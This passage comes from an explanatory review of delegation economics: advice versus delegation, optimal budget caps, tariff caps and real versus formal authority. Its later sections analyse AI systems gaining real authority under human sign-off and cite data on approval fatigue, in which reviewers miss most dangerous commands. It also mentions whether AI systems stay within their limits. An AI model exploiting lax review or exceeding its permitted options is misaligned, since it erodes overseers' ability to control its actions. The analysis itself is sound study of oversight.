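The manager can also give the decision to an intermediary, such as a finance officer who wants slightly larger budgets than she does but smaller ones than the head does. The head advises the officer, who, unlike a mediator, has the authority to make the final decision.

Let the officer's bias be β, somewhere between 0 and b. The officer and the head disagree by only b − β, so the head reveals more to the officer than he would to the manager. The officer then picks the average state in the reported interval plus β. The manager's average loss is therefore

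β² + the loss from advice at a bias of b − β.

At b = 0.25 the head would tell the manager nothing, and full delegation would give her an expected loss of 0.0625. If she instead delegates to an officer with a bias of 0.125, the officer learns from the head whether the state is above or below 0.25. Her expected loss is then 0.0521, of which 0.0365 comes from the remaining uncertainty and 0.0156 from the officer's bias. This fits Dessein's (2000) description of intermediaries as limiting the loss of control while preserving enough communication.

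An intermediary doesn't help when the head's bias, b, is small. Suppose the manager, instead of delegating fully to the head, gives the decision to an officer whose bias is lower by a small amount x. Her loss from biased decisions falls by about 2bx, but she loses about x/3 because the head now has to communicate with someone who disagrees with him. The change therefore helps only if b is above 1/6. When b is between 1/6 and about 0.354, a well-chosen officer is better for her than either full delegation or deciding alone. A ceiling on the head's own choice would be better than an officer over this range, so the officer is mainly useful to a manager who can't specify limits in advance.

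Intermediaries also appear in models with other kinds of conflict. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister doesn't know how far a junior official's interests differ from the minister's, and may do best to give full authority to a senior official who does know. In Che, Dessein and Kartik's *Pandering to Persuade*, an agent must persuade a decision-maker to choose a project over doing nothing, and the decision-maker's best rule can be to delegate to an intermediary.

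### When advice does as well or better

Dessein's result depends on the manager's ability to adjust her response by degrees. When the head asks for a larger budget, she discounts the request, which makes his messages less precise. If she can only say yes or no, she can't discount a recommendation slightly and must either follow it or ignore it.

*Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) analyses this case. A project is either good or bad, and the agent sees an imperfect signal of which it is. Both sides lose if the principal accepts a bad project and gain if she accepts a good one, but the agent gains more. He therefore recommends some projects that she would turn down if she saw his signal.

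In one version of their model, a signal of t between 0 and 1 multiplies the odds that the project is good by t/(1 − t). Suppose that 40 percent of projects are good, and that the principal gains 1 from accepting a good project and loses 1 from accepting a bad one. The agent also loses 1 from a bad project but gains 2 from a good one. The principal would want to accept at signals above 0.6, but the agent recommends acceptance at any signal above about 0.43. A project at his cutoff has only a one in three chance of being good. Still, 62.5 percent of the projects he recommends are good, so she does best to follow every recommendation, which leads to the same outcome as letting him decide.

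Garfagnini and colleagues prove that with an uninformed principal, advice and delegation are equivalent whenever advice is informative. When it isn't, the principal does strictly better by keeping the decision. In the example, the principal would stop listening to the agent only if his extra gain from a good project were more than five times her own gain. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) finds a similar equivalence in a model where the agent must first acquire his information. In that model, it is always optimal for the principal to follow the agent's recommendation, so she gains nothing by giving him the formal right to decide.

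Advice can be better than delegation if the principal has information of her own. In the model of Garfagnini and colleagues, the principal and the agent each see a separate signal about the same project. The principal can decide alone when her signal is very strong or very weak, and delegate otherwise. Asking for advice leads to exactly the same decisions if the agent can only recommend "accept" or "reject". But advice does better if he can send at least one more message, such as a lukewarm recommendation. She can then accept a project with a lukewarm recommendation when her own signal is good and reject it when her signal is poor, whereas an agent who decides for himself knows only that her signal was in the middle range. In their leading example, delegating regardless of her signal is never optimal, because it makes no use of her information.

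In the budget example, she should delegate unless her own information is very good. The head's bias is b = 0.05, so her loss from delegating is b² = 0.0025. As the previous section showed, the head stops telling her anything once the standard deviation of her signal's error is below about 0.09. She then has only her signal, and her loss is roughly the square of that standard deviation. She should therefore keep the decision only if the standard deviation is below about 0.05, meaning that her signal is typically off by less than the head's bias.

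Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof add that Dessein's result holds in general only if the agent is fully informed. Advice can sometimes beat delegation if the agent sees only one of two facts that matter, or if the principal doesn't know the direction or size of the agent's bias. They also test the choice between advice and delegation in a laboratory. Later sections cover unknown bias and the experimental evidence.

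### Sharing control over linked decisions

A firm usually makes several connected decisions, and the manager can hand over some and keep others. Dessein's model has only one decision, so a manager who hands it over no longer needs advice. Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, studies two decisions that depend on the same state and asks whether control over one affects what the agent reveals about the other.

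The answer depends on how the two decisions interact. Suppose the manager sets a division's spending on information technology and the division's head sets its spending on new products. These are *complements* if more of one makes the other more valuable. The head likes to spend too much, so the manager expects high product spending, which makes it worthwhile for her to spend more on technology too. Her choice is then closer to what he wants, so he has less reason to exaggerate. The two are *substitutes* if more of one makes the other less valuable. In that case she responds to his high spending by cutting her own, which moves her choice further from what he wants, so he exaggerates more.

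Alonso shows that sharing control over complementary decisions can be best when the conflict of interest is mild. The manager accepts some overspending on products and in return gets better information for her technology decision. If the quality of communication didn't depend on who controlled what, sharing would never be optimal in his model, because any reason to hand over one decision would be a stronger reason to hand over both. He also finds that she shares control only with an agent who tends to overstate the state, since communication is worse with one who tends to understate it. When the decisions are substitutes, she should either keep both or hand over both.

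## What limits should a delegated decision carry?

A manager who lets the division head set his own budget loses 0.0100 on average when b = 0.1. If she caps his budget at 9 million dollars, she loses 0.0087. She could also set a minimum, rule out certain amounts, or announce a formula that turns his reports into budgets. The theory of delegation is about which of these limits serves her best.

### Every rule is a menu

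Suppose the head reports what his projects merit, on the scale from 0 to 1, and the manager promises to spend his figure minus 0.1, hoping to cancel out his bias. He wants s + 0.1, so he reports s + 0.2 and gets the budget he wants until the state reaches 0.8. Above that, he reports 1 and gets 0.9. The formula therefore produces the same budgets as a ceiling of 0.9.

As the first section explained, if the manager can commit to a list of permitted budgets, the list can replace any rule that assigns one definite budget to each report. Khodabakhsh and colleagues call this the taxation principle. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, recall Holmström's point that delegating to an agent is equivalent to asking him for information and promising to act on it in a particular way. So the manager can decide which budgets should be on the list instead of comparing rules.

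This is possible because her rule can use neither payments nor chance. If she could charge the head for larger budgets, say by docking his bonus, the list would consist of budgets with prices attached. If her rule could involve chance, the list would include lotteries over budgets.

### The best cap

The head always wants too much, so a floor has no use in the running example, and the natural limit is a cap. Suppose the manager raises an existing cap slightly. Nothing changes in the states where the head was already below it. Where the cap binds, the budget goes up, which helps her if the state is above the cap and hurts her if it is below. With squared losses, these effects balance when the cap equals the average state among the cases in which it binds. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the condition in a general form. If ŝ is the lowest state in which the cap binds, then

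ŝ + b = average of s, given that s is at least ŝ.

The left side is the cap, because a head in state ŝ wants exactly that much. When all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the right side is (ŝ + 1)/2, so ŝ = 1 − 2b and the cap is 1 − b.

Below ŝ the head overspends by b, and the manager loses b². Above ŝ she spends the average of an interval of length 2b, so her expected loss there is (2b)²/12. Weighting each by its probability gives

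(1 − 2b)·b² + 2b·(2b)²/12 = b² − (4/3)b³.

With b = 0.1, the cap is 0.9 and binds in states above 0.8. Her loss is 0.0100 in the four fifths of cases below that point and averages 0.0033 in the rest, for an overall average of 0.0087. The cap rules out some budgets she would want if she knew the state. For example, a division that merits 9.8 million gets only 9 million. A looser cap of 10 million, which rules out only budgets that are too high in every state, would leave her with an average loss of 0.0093.

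| Bias b | Best cap | Binds in states above | Loss with the cap | Full delegation | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.0293 | 0.0400 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.0540 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.0747 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 |
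| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

The cap matters little when the bias is small but a great deal when it is large. At b = 0.3, a manager choosing only between full delegation and deciding alone would decide alone, but limited delegation is much better than either.

The head uses budgets between b and 1 − b, so his effective range has length 1 − 2b. This range shrinks steadily as b grows and disappears at b = 1/2, where the cap is 0.5 and binds in every state. Advice becomes worthless at half that bias, b = 1/4. Between 1/4 and 1/2, the manager can learn nothing by asking the head what his projects merit, but she still gains by giving him some freedom. Ball and Gao note that a larger bias also lowers the best cap in their more general setting, if the agent already knows the state. A later section covers cases where a better aligned agent should get less discretion.

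### When the list should have gaps

So far the list has included every budget up to the cap. Holmström proved that a best delegation set exists and showed, for an example with squared losses, that a single interval beats every other set. In 2006, David Martimort and Aggey Semenov gave a sufficient condition for an interval to be best under other distributions of the state, keeping squared losses and a constant bias. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) allowed the bias to vary with the state and gave a necessary and sufficient condition. *The Theory Of Optimal Delegation With An Application To Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2011; published 2013) extended the analysis beyond squared losses, with the earlier result as a special case.

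To see what these conditions involve, suppose the manager strikes out a narrow band of budgets of width 2h. Heads who wanted something in the lower half of the band now take its bottom edge, which is closer to what she wants. Those in the upper half take its top edge, which is further away. If f is the density of the state (how likely states near a given value are) and f′ is its slope, her average loss changes by about

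(2/3)h³·(f + b·f′).

When all states are equally likely, f′ is zero and the gap hurts her. It helps only if the density falls so steeply that states in the lower half are much more common than states in the upper half. With b = 0.1, the density would have to fall by more than about 10 percent for each extra 100,000 dollars.

For squared losses and a constant upward bias, the general conditions for a cap to be optimal reduce to two. F(s) is the probability that the state is at most s.

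1. F(s) + b·f(s) never falls as s rises from its lowest value to ŝ.
2. For every s above ŝ, the average of the states from s upwards is at most s + b.

The first condition ensures that the manager can't gain by leaving gaps in the options below the cap, since f + b·f′ is the slope of F + b·f. The second ensures that she can't gain by adding an option above the cap. If she added one, the head would choose it in states above some s. At s he is indifferent between the cap and the new option, because his ideal, s + b, lies halfway between them. The manager would gain only if the average of the states above s were closer to the new option than to the cap, which the condition excludes.

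In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek show that a cap is optimal for any smooth distribution if the bias, b, is small enough. In their exponential example, the density falls by a factor of about 2.7 every time the state rises by β. A cap is best when b is below β, and the principal should decide alone when b is above it. With a bias of $1 million, she should decide alone if the density falls by more than 63 percent for each $1 million rise in the state.

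Sometimes it is best to leave a gap in the range of permitted budgets. Suppose nine divisions in ten merit between 0 and 5 million, while the tenth must replace its plant and merits between 9 and 10 million, with all amounts equally likely within each group. With b = 0.1, the manager should permit any budget up to 4 million, or exactly 9.5 million. The head of an ordinary division that merits 5 million wants 6 million, but would still choose 4 million over 9.5 million because it is closer. Each group therefore faces the limit the manager would set if she could tell the groups apart, so no other list of permitted budgets can do better. Her loss is 0.0067, compared with 0.0091 under the best simple cap.

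A gap can also be best when all states are equally likely, if the two people disagree about how strongly to react. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, studied a bias that changes with the state. Suppose the manager's ideal spending ranges from 0 to 10 million, depending on the projects, while a cautious head's ranges only from 3.3 to 6.7 million. On a scale from 0 to 1, her ideal in state s is s and his is 1/3 + s/3. By her standards, he wants to spend too much when projects are poor and too little when they are good. The best list contains only 2.5 million and 7.5 million, neither of which he would choose if he were free. Her loss is 0.0208, compared with 0.0370 under full delegation. A two-action menu like this can be optimal once her ideal moves more than twice as fast as his, and here it moves three times as fast.

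The head would prefer that she never consult him. His average loss would be 0.0093 if she always spent 5 million, but it is 0.0301 with the two-item list. Melumad and Shibano found that, when the two parties disagree enough, communication generally benefits the decision-maker and harms the informed party.

Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, give sufficient conditions for lists that mix intervals with isolated actions. In one example, the principal wants to spend nothing in most of the lower half of states and the maximum in most of the upper half, with a narrow transition in between. The agent's ideal spending rises evenly from 0 to 1. If the transition covers the middle quarter of states, the best list leaves out everything between about 0.07 and 0.93, so the agent can fine-tune spending only near the two ends.

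Gaps can also encourage the agent to learn the state when learning it takes effort. In Ball and Gao's model, the best list often has a gap around the action he would choose if he stayed ignorant. In the running example, an ignorant head would choose 0.6, the average state plus his bias. Removing budgets near 0.6 makes staying ignorant worse for him, so he investigates more.

A manager who doesn't know the distribution well may still prefer a simple limit to an elaborate list. Khodabakhsh and colleagues compared the two when the options are separate items, such as machines, each with its own known bias. If the items' values are independent, allowing every item whose bias is below a well-chosen threshold gives at least a third of the value of the best list. The guarantee fails if the agent has an alternative of uncertain value that the manager can't forbid, such as keeping the old machine.

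### Chance and paperwork

The manager could also answer large requests with a random budget, so that a head who doesn't need the money would rather ask for less. With squared losses, this adds the budget's variance to each one's expected loss, so it works like paperwork that wastes the same amount of effort on both sides. Amador and Bagwell call such waste "money burning". They prove that when the principal's losses curve no more sharply than the agent's, the conditions that make an interval optimal also rule out any gain from money burning. In the running example, therefore, no lottery improves on the cap of 0.9. Eugen Kováč and Tymofiy Mylovanov reached a similar conclusion about randomised rules in 2009.

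*Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2009) shows that the best contract can attach pure red tape to certain actions, even though the principal indirectly pays for it because the agent must be willing to take the job. Some bureaucracy may therefore exist to discourage requests, though the result does not show how much.

### Keeping the promise

All of this assumes that the manager keeps her word and doesn't override the head. When he chooses less than the cap of 0.9, she would like to take back 1 million dollars, as under full delegation. When he chooses 0.9, she has no wish to change it, because 0.9 is the average of the states in which he chooses it.

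If she may do so, the scheme becomes advice, and she loses at least 0.0308. The ability to commit therefore matters more to her than the cap, which reduces her loss by only 0.0013 compared with full delegation.

Firms often can't bind themselves by contract in this way. An owner can usually take back authority, which is why Alonso and Matouschek quote the remark that decision rights within firms are "loaned, not owned". They study whether a principal's concern for her reputation can replace a binding promise. A manager faces a new head every year, and everyone learns the state after each decision. If she ever overrules a head, later ones stop trusting her, and she gets only ordinary advice from then on. She keeps her promise if

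b² ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (loss from advice − loss under the cap),

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on a loss next year relative to the same loss this year. The left side is what she gains by taking back the excess once. With b = 0.1 she needs a δ of at least 0.31, which even a fairly impatient manager would have. The requirement rises to 0.60 at b = 0.25 and 0.95 at b = 0.4, because the temptation grows while the cap's advantage over advice shrinks. Reputation is thus least reliable with the most biased agents.

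A manager who is too impatient to sustain the cap can still do better than plain advice by promising a smaller concession. Suppose b = 0.1 and she offers three budgets, 1.17, 3.5 and 7.83 million, each half a million more than she would choose after hearing the head's report. Her loss is 0.0184, and she needs a δ of only 0.17 to keep this promise. The head reveals more than he would if she conceded nothing, because her concession halves the gap between their preferred budgets. Alonso and Matouschek prove that whenever the principal can't credibly concede the full bias, a list of separate options is optimal. They give the example of a dean who lets a department hire either two junior professors or one senior professor, but not three juniors, even if the junior candidates are unusually good.

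The agent also has to respect the limits. These models assume that he can't choose anything off the list, and a later section covers whether AI systems stay within their limits.

### Tariff caps

Amador and Bagwell apply the theory to trade agreements. Governments in the World Trade Organization (WTO) mostly negotiate ceilings on tariffs, called "bound" rates, rather than exact tariffs. In the model, two governments sign an agreement that maximises their expected joint welfare. The importing government later learns how much pressure it faces from domestic industries that compete with imports, and then sets its tariff.

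The principal is the two governments acting together before they know the pressure, and the agent is the importing government afterwards. The importing government knows more about its own politics than its partner does, but it sets tariffs higher than is jointly best because it ignores the harm to the exporting country. The assumption that the principal can't pay the agent also fits reasonably well, since governments rarely settle WTO disputes with explicit money transfers.

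With linear demand and supply, a tariff cap is optimal if higher levels of political pressure are at least as likely as lower ones, or if likelihood doesn't fall too quickly as pressure rises. This is the same kind of condition as in the budget example. The model also accounts for "binding overhang", the practice of charging less than the bound rate. Under an optimal cap, a government should charge less than the ceiling whenever political pressure is low, just as the division head spends less than 9 million in most states. Overhang therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the negotiators set the ceiling carelessly.

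The result depends on pressure varying continuously. Kyle Bagwell showed in 2009 that a cap is not the best arrangement in the same trade model if pressure can take only two values. The theory could explain why negotiators choose ceilings, but its fit with WTO practice doesn't show that the WTO's ceilings are at the right level.

### Several decisions at once

An agent often makes many decisions, which the principal can limit jointly. Suppose one head sets budgets for 100 unrelated projects, each with its own state between 0 and 1, and wants 0.1 too much for each. If the manager caps each budget at 0.9, she loses 0.0087 per project. She could instead cap the total at 50, the sum she expects the projects to merit, and let the head divide it freely.

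He would like to spend about 60 in total, so the cap almost always binds. Because his losses are squared, he cuts every project by the same amount, and each one receives

its own state + (0.5 − the average of all 100 states).

His bias no longer affects the allocation, because the cap stops him from giving more to everything, and he and the manager agree about which projects deserve more than others. The remaining error is the gap between 0.5 and the actual average, which is small with 100 independent projects. Her loss falls to about 0.0008 per project, less than a tenth of what it was with separate caps.

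Alex Frankel showed in 2016 that a limit of this form is optimal when the states are independent and follow the same normal distribution, and the bias is constant. Even without the normal distribution, the principal's result approaches what she could achieve with full information as the number of decisions grows. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) gives conditions under which a broader class of joint limits is optimal, even compared with rules that use chance. The advantage of a joint cap depends on the decisions being largely unrelated. If a boom made all 100 projects more valuable, a fixed total would stop the head from responding.

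Delegated procurement adds a third party, the supplier, who also has private information. In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2026) study an organisation that buys through one of its divisions. The division knows how useful the goods are but cares too little about their cost, and only the supplier knows what they cost to make. The division offers the supplier a menu of quantities and prices to choose from, rather than picking a single action itself.

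The organisation can't talk to the supplier directly, so it can only restrict which menus the division may offer. A menu may reveal how much the organisation needs the goods, and the supplier must still be willing to choose from it as intended after learning this. Thereze and Vaidya find that the best restriction still resembles a cap. The division may offer any menu that keeps expected spending below a limit. Under further assumptions about the supplier's costs, the organisation can set a maximum price for each quantity and let the division negotiate below it, without inspecting the menus.

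## Who really decides when the person in charge is uninformed?

So far the division head has known the state from the start. In Aghion and Tirole's model, both sides begin uninformed, and how much each learns depends on who has the right to decide.

### Two people looking for a project

Suppose the manager and the head must choose which of several new products to develop, if any. The products all look alike at first. The one that is best for her would earn her a profit of B, and the one that is best for him would give him a private benefit of b, such as valuable experience. For each of them, at least one product is so bad that they would rather develop nothing than pick one at random.

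On average, he gets βb if they develop her favourite, and she gets αB if they develop his. The numbers α and β, which are above 0 and at most 1, measure *congruence*. In the simplest version of the model, each equals the probability that the same product is best for both people.

The manager chooses an effort E, which is also the probability that she learns what every product is worth to her. Otherwise she learns nothing. The head chooses an effort e in the same way. Effort lowers their payoffs by g_P(E) and g_A(e) respectively, and each extra bit of effort lowers them by more than the last.

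Under retained control, an informed manager picks her favourite. If she has learned nothing and the head is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because αB is better than nothing. He then has real authority, although she could have refused. (With the veto discussed earlier, she could only fall back on a default, but here an informed manager can substitute the product she likes best.) Their expected payoffs are

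- for the principal, EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)
- for the agent, Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e).

Under full delegation, an informed head picks his favourite and she can't stop him. If only she is informed, she suggests her favourite and he accepts it. The payoffs become

- for the principal, eαB + (1 − e)EB − g_P(E)
- for the agent, eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g_A(e).

Each side works until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in. This gives two conditions for each arrangement:

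| | Principal's effort | Agent's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Retained control | (1 − αe)B = g_P′(E) | (1 − E)b = g_A′(e) |
| Full delegation | (1 − e)B = g_P′(E) | (1 − βE)b = g_A′(e) |

When the manager keeps control, the head's work is wasted whenever she is informed too, so his reward for learning is only (1 − E)b. When he has the right to decide, he can always act on what he learns, so he works harder. She works less, because what she learns matters only if he has learned nothing. Delegation therefore increases the head's initiative, but the manager loses some control over the choice of project.

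In this model, nobody knows in advance which project is right, and a manager who investigates more makes the head's own search less worthwhile. Supervision has the opposite effect in many other models. For example, checking more tax returns makes taxpayers more honest, because what counts as cheating is already clear.

### An illustration with numbers

Let both benefits be 1, let each effort cost its own square, and let both congruences equal c. If the manager keeps authority, the conditions are 1 − ce = 2E and 1 − E = 2e. Solving them gives

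E = (2 − c)/(4 − c) and e = 1/(4 − c).

Her payoff simplifies to E² + ce, which equals 4/(4 − c)². If she delegates, the two efforts change places and her payoff is

[c(2 − c)(4 − c) + 1]/(4 − c)².

Delegation is better when c(2 − c)(4 − c) is more than 3. That holds for c between about 0.70 and 1.

| Congruence c | Effort of whoever decides | Effort of the other | Principal's payoff if she decides | Principal's payoff if the agent decides |
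|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.459 | 0.270 | 0.292 | 0.211 |
| 0.5 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.327 | 0.296 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.391 | 0.398 |
| 0.9 | 0.355 | 0.323 | 0.416 | 0.423 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.444 |

At c = 0.8, the chance that at least one of them learns something is 57 percent with or without delegation. Delegation lowers the manager's average profit from 0.531 to 0.495, because the head gets his favourite more often. But it also lowers the cost of her effort from 0.141 to 0.098, so she is better off delegating. At c = 0.5, delegating would save her 0.102 in effort but lose her 0.133 in profit, so she should keep control.

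In this example, delegation is worthwhile because it takes work off the manager. The head would also rather not decide. At c = 0.8, he gets 0.398 if the manager decides and 0.391 if he does, whereas a head who already knew the state always wanted to decide.

The cut-off of 0.70 depends on the costs assumed here, and the gain from delegating never exceeds 0.008. Some of the advice Aghion and Tirole draw from the model doesn't depend on such details, including that a principal should keep the decisions she already knows well. If her chance of being informed is fixed and is at least α, she would prefer a head with authority to stay ignorant, so she gains nothing by giving him authority.

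They also consider delegation as a way to make a job attractive. If efforts are fixed, the right to decide matters only when both people are informed. When they are, having it is worth (1 − α)B to her and (1 − β)b to him. She should hand over the decisions in which his stake is large relative to hers, such as how he dresses, and pay him less or keep control of something else in return.

Who has authority also affects what the head tells the manager. Suppose he knows something that would make her investigation easier, such as that half the products aren't worth looking at. If he has the right to decide, he gains by telling her, because her suggestions help him when he has found nothing. If he doesn't, he tells her only if β is greater than e, because a better informed manager will overrule him more often. In the illustration, a head with a congruence below about 0.27 would not tell her.

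### Why a promise not to interfere is hard to believe

Suppose c = 0.9 and the manager promises that she won't investigate. If the head believed her, he would raise his effort to 0.5 and she would get 0.45, more than she gets from either arrangement in the table. But once he is working that hard, she can raise her payoff to 0.526 by investigating with an effort of 0.275. He can work this out, so the promise has no effect.

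A manager with too much to do can more credibly promise not to interfere. Suppose she supervises two division heads instead of one, divides her attention equally between them, and has an effort cost equal to the square of her total effort. Her chance of being informed about each division falls from 0.355 to 0.155. Each head's effort rises from 0.323 to 0.423 because he expects her to interfere less. Her payoff per division rises from 0.416 to 0.428. With less congruent heads, the loss of control matters more, and at c = 0.5 her payoff per division falls from 0.327 to 0.280.

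Aghion and Tirole show that a principal with the best number of subordinates is always overloaded, meaning that the last one would lower her profit if nobody's behaviour changed. They remark that she would be better off promising to spend time playing golf, but the promise wouldn't be credible. Urgency has a similar effect. If a product will soon be obsolete, each week of checking costs a larger share of its profits, so the principal checks briefly and then approves whatever her subordinate proposed.

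Even an informed manager may want to try to build a reputation for overruling heads only when a proposal would lose her money, so that later heads will keep working. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, go further. They argue that formal authority stays at the top of the organisation because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so any delegation below that is informal and rests only on the boss's reputation.

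The illustration suggests how fragile such a promise can be. Suppose c = 0.8, the head's favourite is worth 0.8 to the manager, and she has found a product worth 1. Overruling him gains her 0.2 now. If she then loses her heads' trust for good, her payoff falls by 0.007 a year, the difference between the two payoffs in the table. She keeps her promise only if she gives next year's payoff at least 97 percent of the weight of this year's. In the earlier budget example with a bias of 0.1, the minimum was 31 percent. Trust matters more there, because a manager who loses it must rely on very imprecise advice.

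Delegation is easier to sustain if disagreement disappears once people know the facts. *Credibility, efficiency and the structure of authority* (Hidir and Migrow, 2021) studies a principal and an agent who would choose differently if neither knew the state, but who agree once they know it. A principal who is better at finding out the state can then leave the decision to the agent. If he is uninformed, he follows her advice, because it is probably based on knowledge. He overrules her only when he knows the state, and then he chooses what she would want if she knew it too. She therefore has no reason to take the decision back, and she keeps much of the real authority through her advice.

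### When an AI does some of the searching

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) replace the principal's own investigation with an AI system that finds her favourite project with probability E, without further effort from her. The agent is a person who has to be motivated, such as a truck driver who might detour through a friend's town or a hiring manager with prejudices. In this model, the AI is therefore better aligned with the principal than the person is, and she has to decide which of them gets the final say.

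The person's two effort conditions are the same as before. He works less when the AI decides, and the authors describe this as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". If he decides, he still works less when the AI is more capable, provided its recommendations are of some use to him. The principal should give the AI authority when

(effort if the person decides) ÷ (effort if the AI decides) ≤ (1 − E)/(1 − E/α).

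If E is at least α, she should let the AI decide, however hard the person would work. In the illustration with squared effort costs and equal congruences, letting the AI decide is never worse for her. Delegating to the head was worthwhile there only because it saved her effort, and she no longer has any effort to save.

The person should have the final say when his choices suit her but her choices don't suit him. Take α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and an AI that succeeds 40 percent of the time. If he has the final say, he raises his effort from 0.30 to 0.46 to avoid depending on the AI. Her payoff is then 0.63, compared with 0.56 if the AI decides.

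A more capable AI can also leave the principal worse off. Suppose both congruences are 0.9 and effort costs half its square, so that a worker without AI always finds a project and the principal gets 0.9. She then adds an AI that succeeds half the time. If the AI has the final say, the worker's effort falls to 0.5 and she gets 0.725; if the worker has it, she gets 0.72. The AI would have to succeed about 89 percent of the time before adding it made her better off.

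This result depends on how strongly effort responds. If the same effort is twice as burdensome, the principal gets only 0.45 from the person alone and 0.61 with the AI, and any further improvement in the AI helps her. Athey and colleagues prove that the principal always benefits from a better AI if the person's interests are far enough from hers or his effort is not too responsive. Otherwise she may prefer a deliberately unreliable AI, or even an "antagonistic" one, whose recommendations the person dislikes so much that he works to make them unnecessary. These results come from a model, and the paper offers no data on how much people's effort actually falls.

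### Real authority under human sign-off

In many current uses of AI, the positions are reversed, with the system making proposals and a person holding the right to refuse. This resembles a version of the original model in which the principal investigates only after she receives a proposal. Her effort condition is then

(1 − α)B = g_P′(E).

With B = 1 and squared costs, she learns enough to judge the proposal for herself with probability (1 − c)/2. That is 25 percent at c = 0.5, 10 percent at c = 0.8 and 1 percent at c = 0.98. When proposals are better on average, she checks them less, so the proposer has real authority more often.

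Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep formal sign-off. This reverses the arrangement in the previous section, where the manager listed the permitted budgets and the head chose one. If the system offers the manager 6, 6.5 and 7 million, she can reject the highest figure and feel that she has decided, though she might have chosen 5 million if it had been listed. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the same point about hypotheses and evidence in research.

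Park adds that some of this authority belongs to the company that sells the system, because the company's training limits what the system will recommend. He calls this "stacked delegation". In his experiments with 20 business dilemmas, an openly available model became much less able to adapt its recommendations to context after alignment training, which fits a model to its developer's chosen values. Commercial models were about as rigid or more so. The experiments show that customers can't freely adjust what such systems recommend. They don't measure how often managers follow the recommendations, so the claim about real authority still rests on the theory.

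*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) disputes part of this account. It assumes that an AI agent, unlike a human official, has no interest in gaining authority, and concludes that the power goes to whoever designs and configures the agent. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent gains authority because he is informed and the principal isn't, whether or not he wants it. The objection does change whose preferences α measures. They may be those of the vendor or department that set up the system.

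Approving without checking can be sensible in the model, which assumes that proposals are worth accepting on average. Suppose 99 proposals in 100 bring a gain of 1 and the other brings a loss of 50. A reviewer who approves everything gains an average of 0.49 per proposal, so she is right to prefer this to refusing everything, but she doesn't stop the bad one. If the loss were 200, she would lose about 1 per proposal on average by approving everything.

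The person in charge can stop a bad proposal only if she can recognise it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need adequate information, competence and time, and must be able to refuse in practice. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* adds that they must be able to see objections and request further checks.

### How often people check

Some of the most direct figures come from Claude Code, a programming tool in which Anthropic's AI model Claude writes and runs software. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, using the company's data, reported that users approved 93 percent of requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto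 mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave the figure as 97 percent.

An approval rate alone doesn't show how many people checked. Anthropic notes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and if 97 percent of them deserve approval, a perfectly careful user would approve 97 percent. A better test is what people do with commands known to be dangerous. According to an account of the August data on the website Hyrax, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6 percent), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89 percent).

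The testers also got worse during a session, blocking roughly 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Overload would explain the drop if each further check takes more attention than the last. But a person who has just seen 50 harmless requests may also assume the next one is harmless, and the figures don't distinguish between the two explanations. Anthropic published the data to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own classifier as the default, so independent measurements would be valuable.

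Gans (2017) anticipated the problem in slides on "real machine authority" in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. He asked what happens if human judgment gets worse as people monitor more situations, and sketched a point beyond which the machine should have authority.

But Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they are shown, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual prompts by reflex. The model predicts such a difference, because a plan shapes all the work that follows and the principal investigates more when she has more at stake. Plans may also be further from what users want than single commands are, which would lower α and lead to more checking. Either way, a user who rejects a poor plan has influenced the direction of the work, even if she then approves every command that carries it out.

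Skipping checks can also harm other people. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models a population in which each person saves time by relying on AI output without verifying it, while shared standards of accuracy decline. Everyone would be better off if everyone checked, but no one gains by checking alone. Hila argues that institutional norms can change this by making verification something people owe one another. The argument is theoretical, and Hila doesn't estimate how close any real organisation is to that situation.

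## Does a better aligned agent always deserve more discretion?

In the running example the best cap is 1 − b, so a head with a smaller bias gets more discretion. Political scientists call the general idea the *ally principle* and use it to explain how much discretion a legislature leaves to a government agency. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) splits the principle into two claims.

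1. Given a choice between two agents who are otherwise alike, the principal prefers to appoint the one with the smaller bias.
2. She gives that agent more discretion, meaning that his delegation set contains every action in the other agent's set and some further ones.

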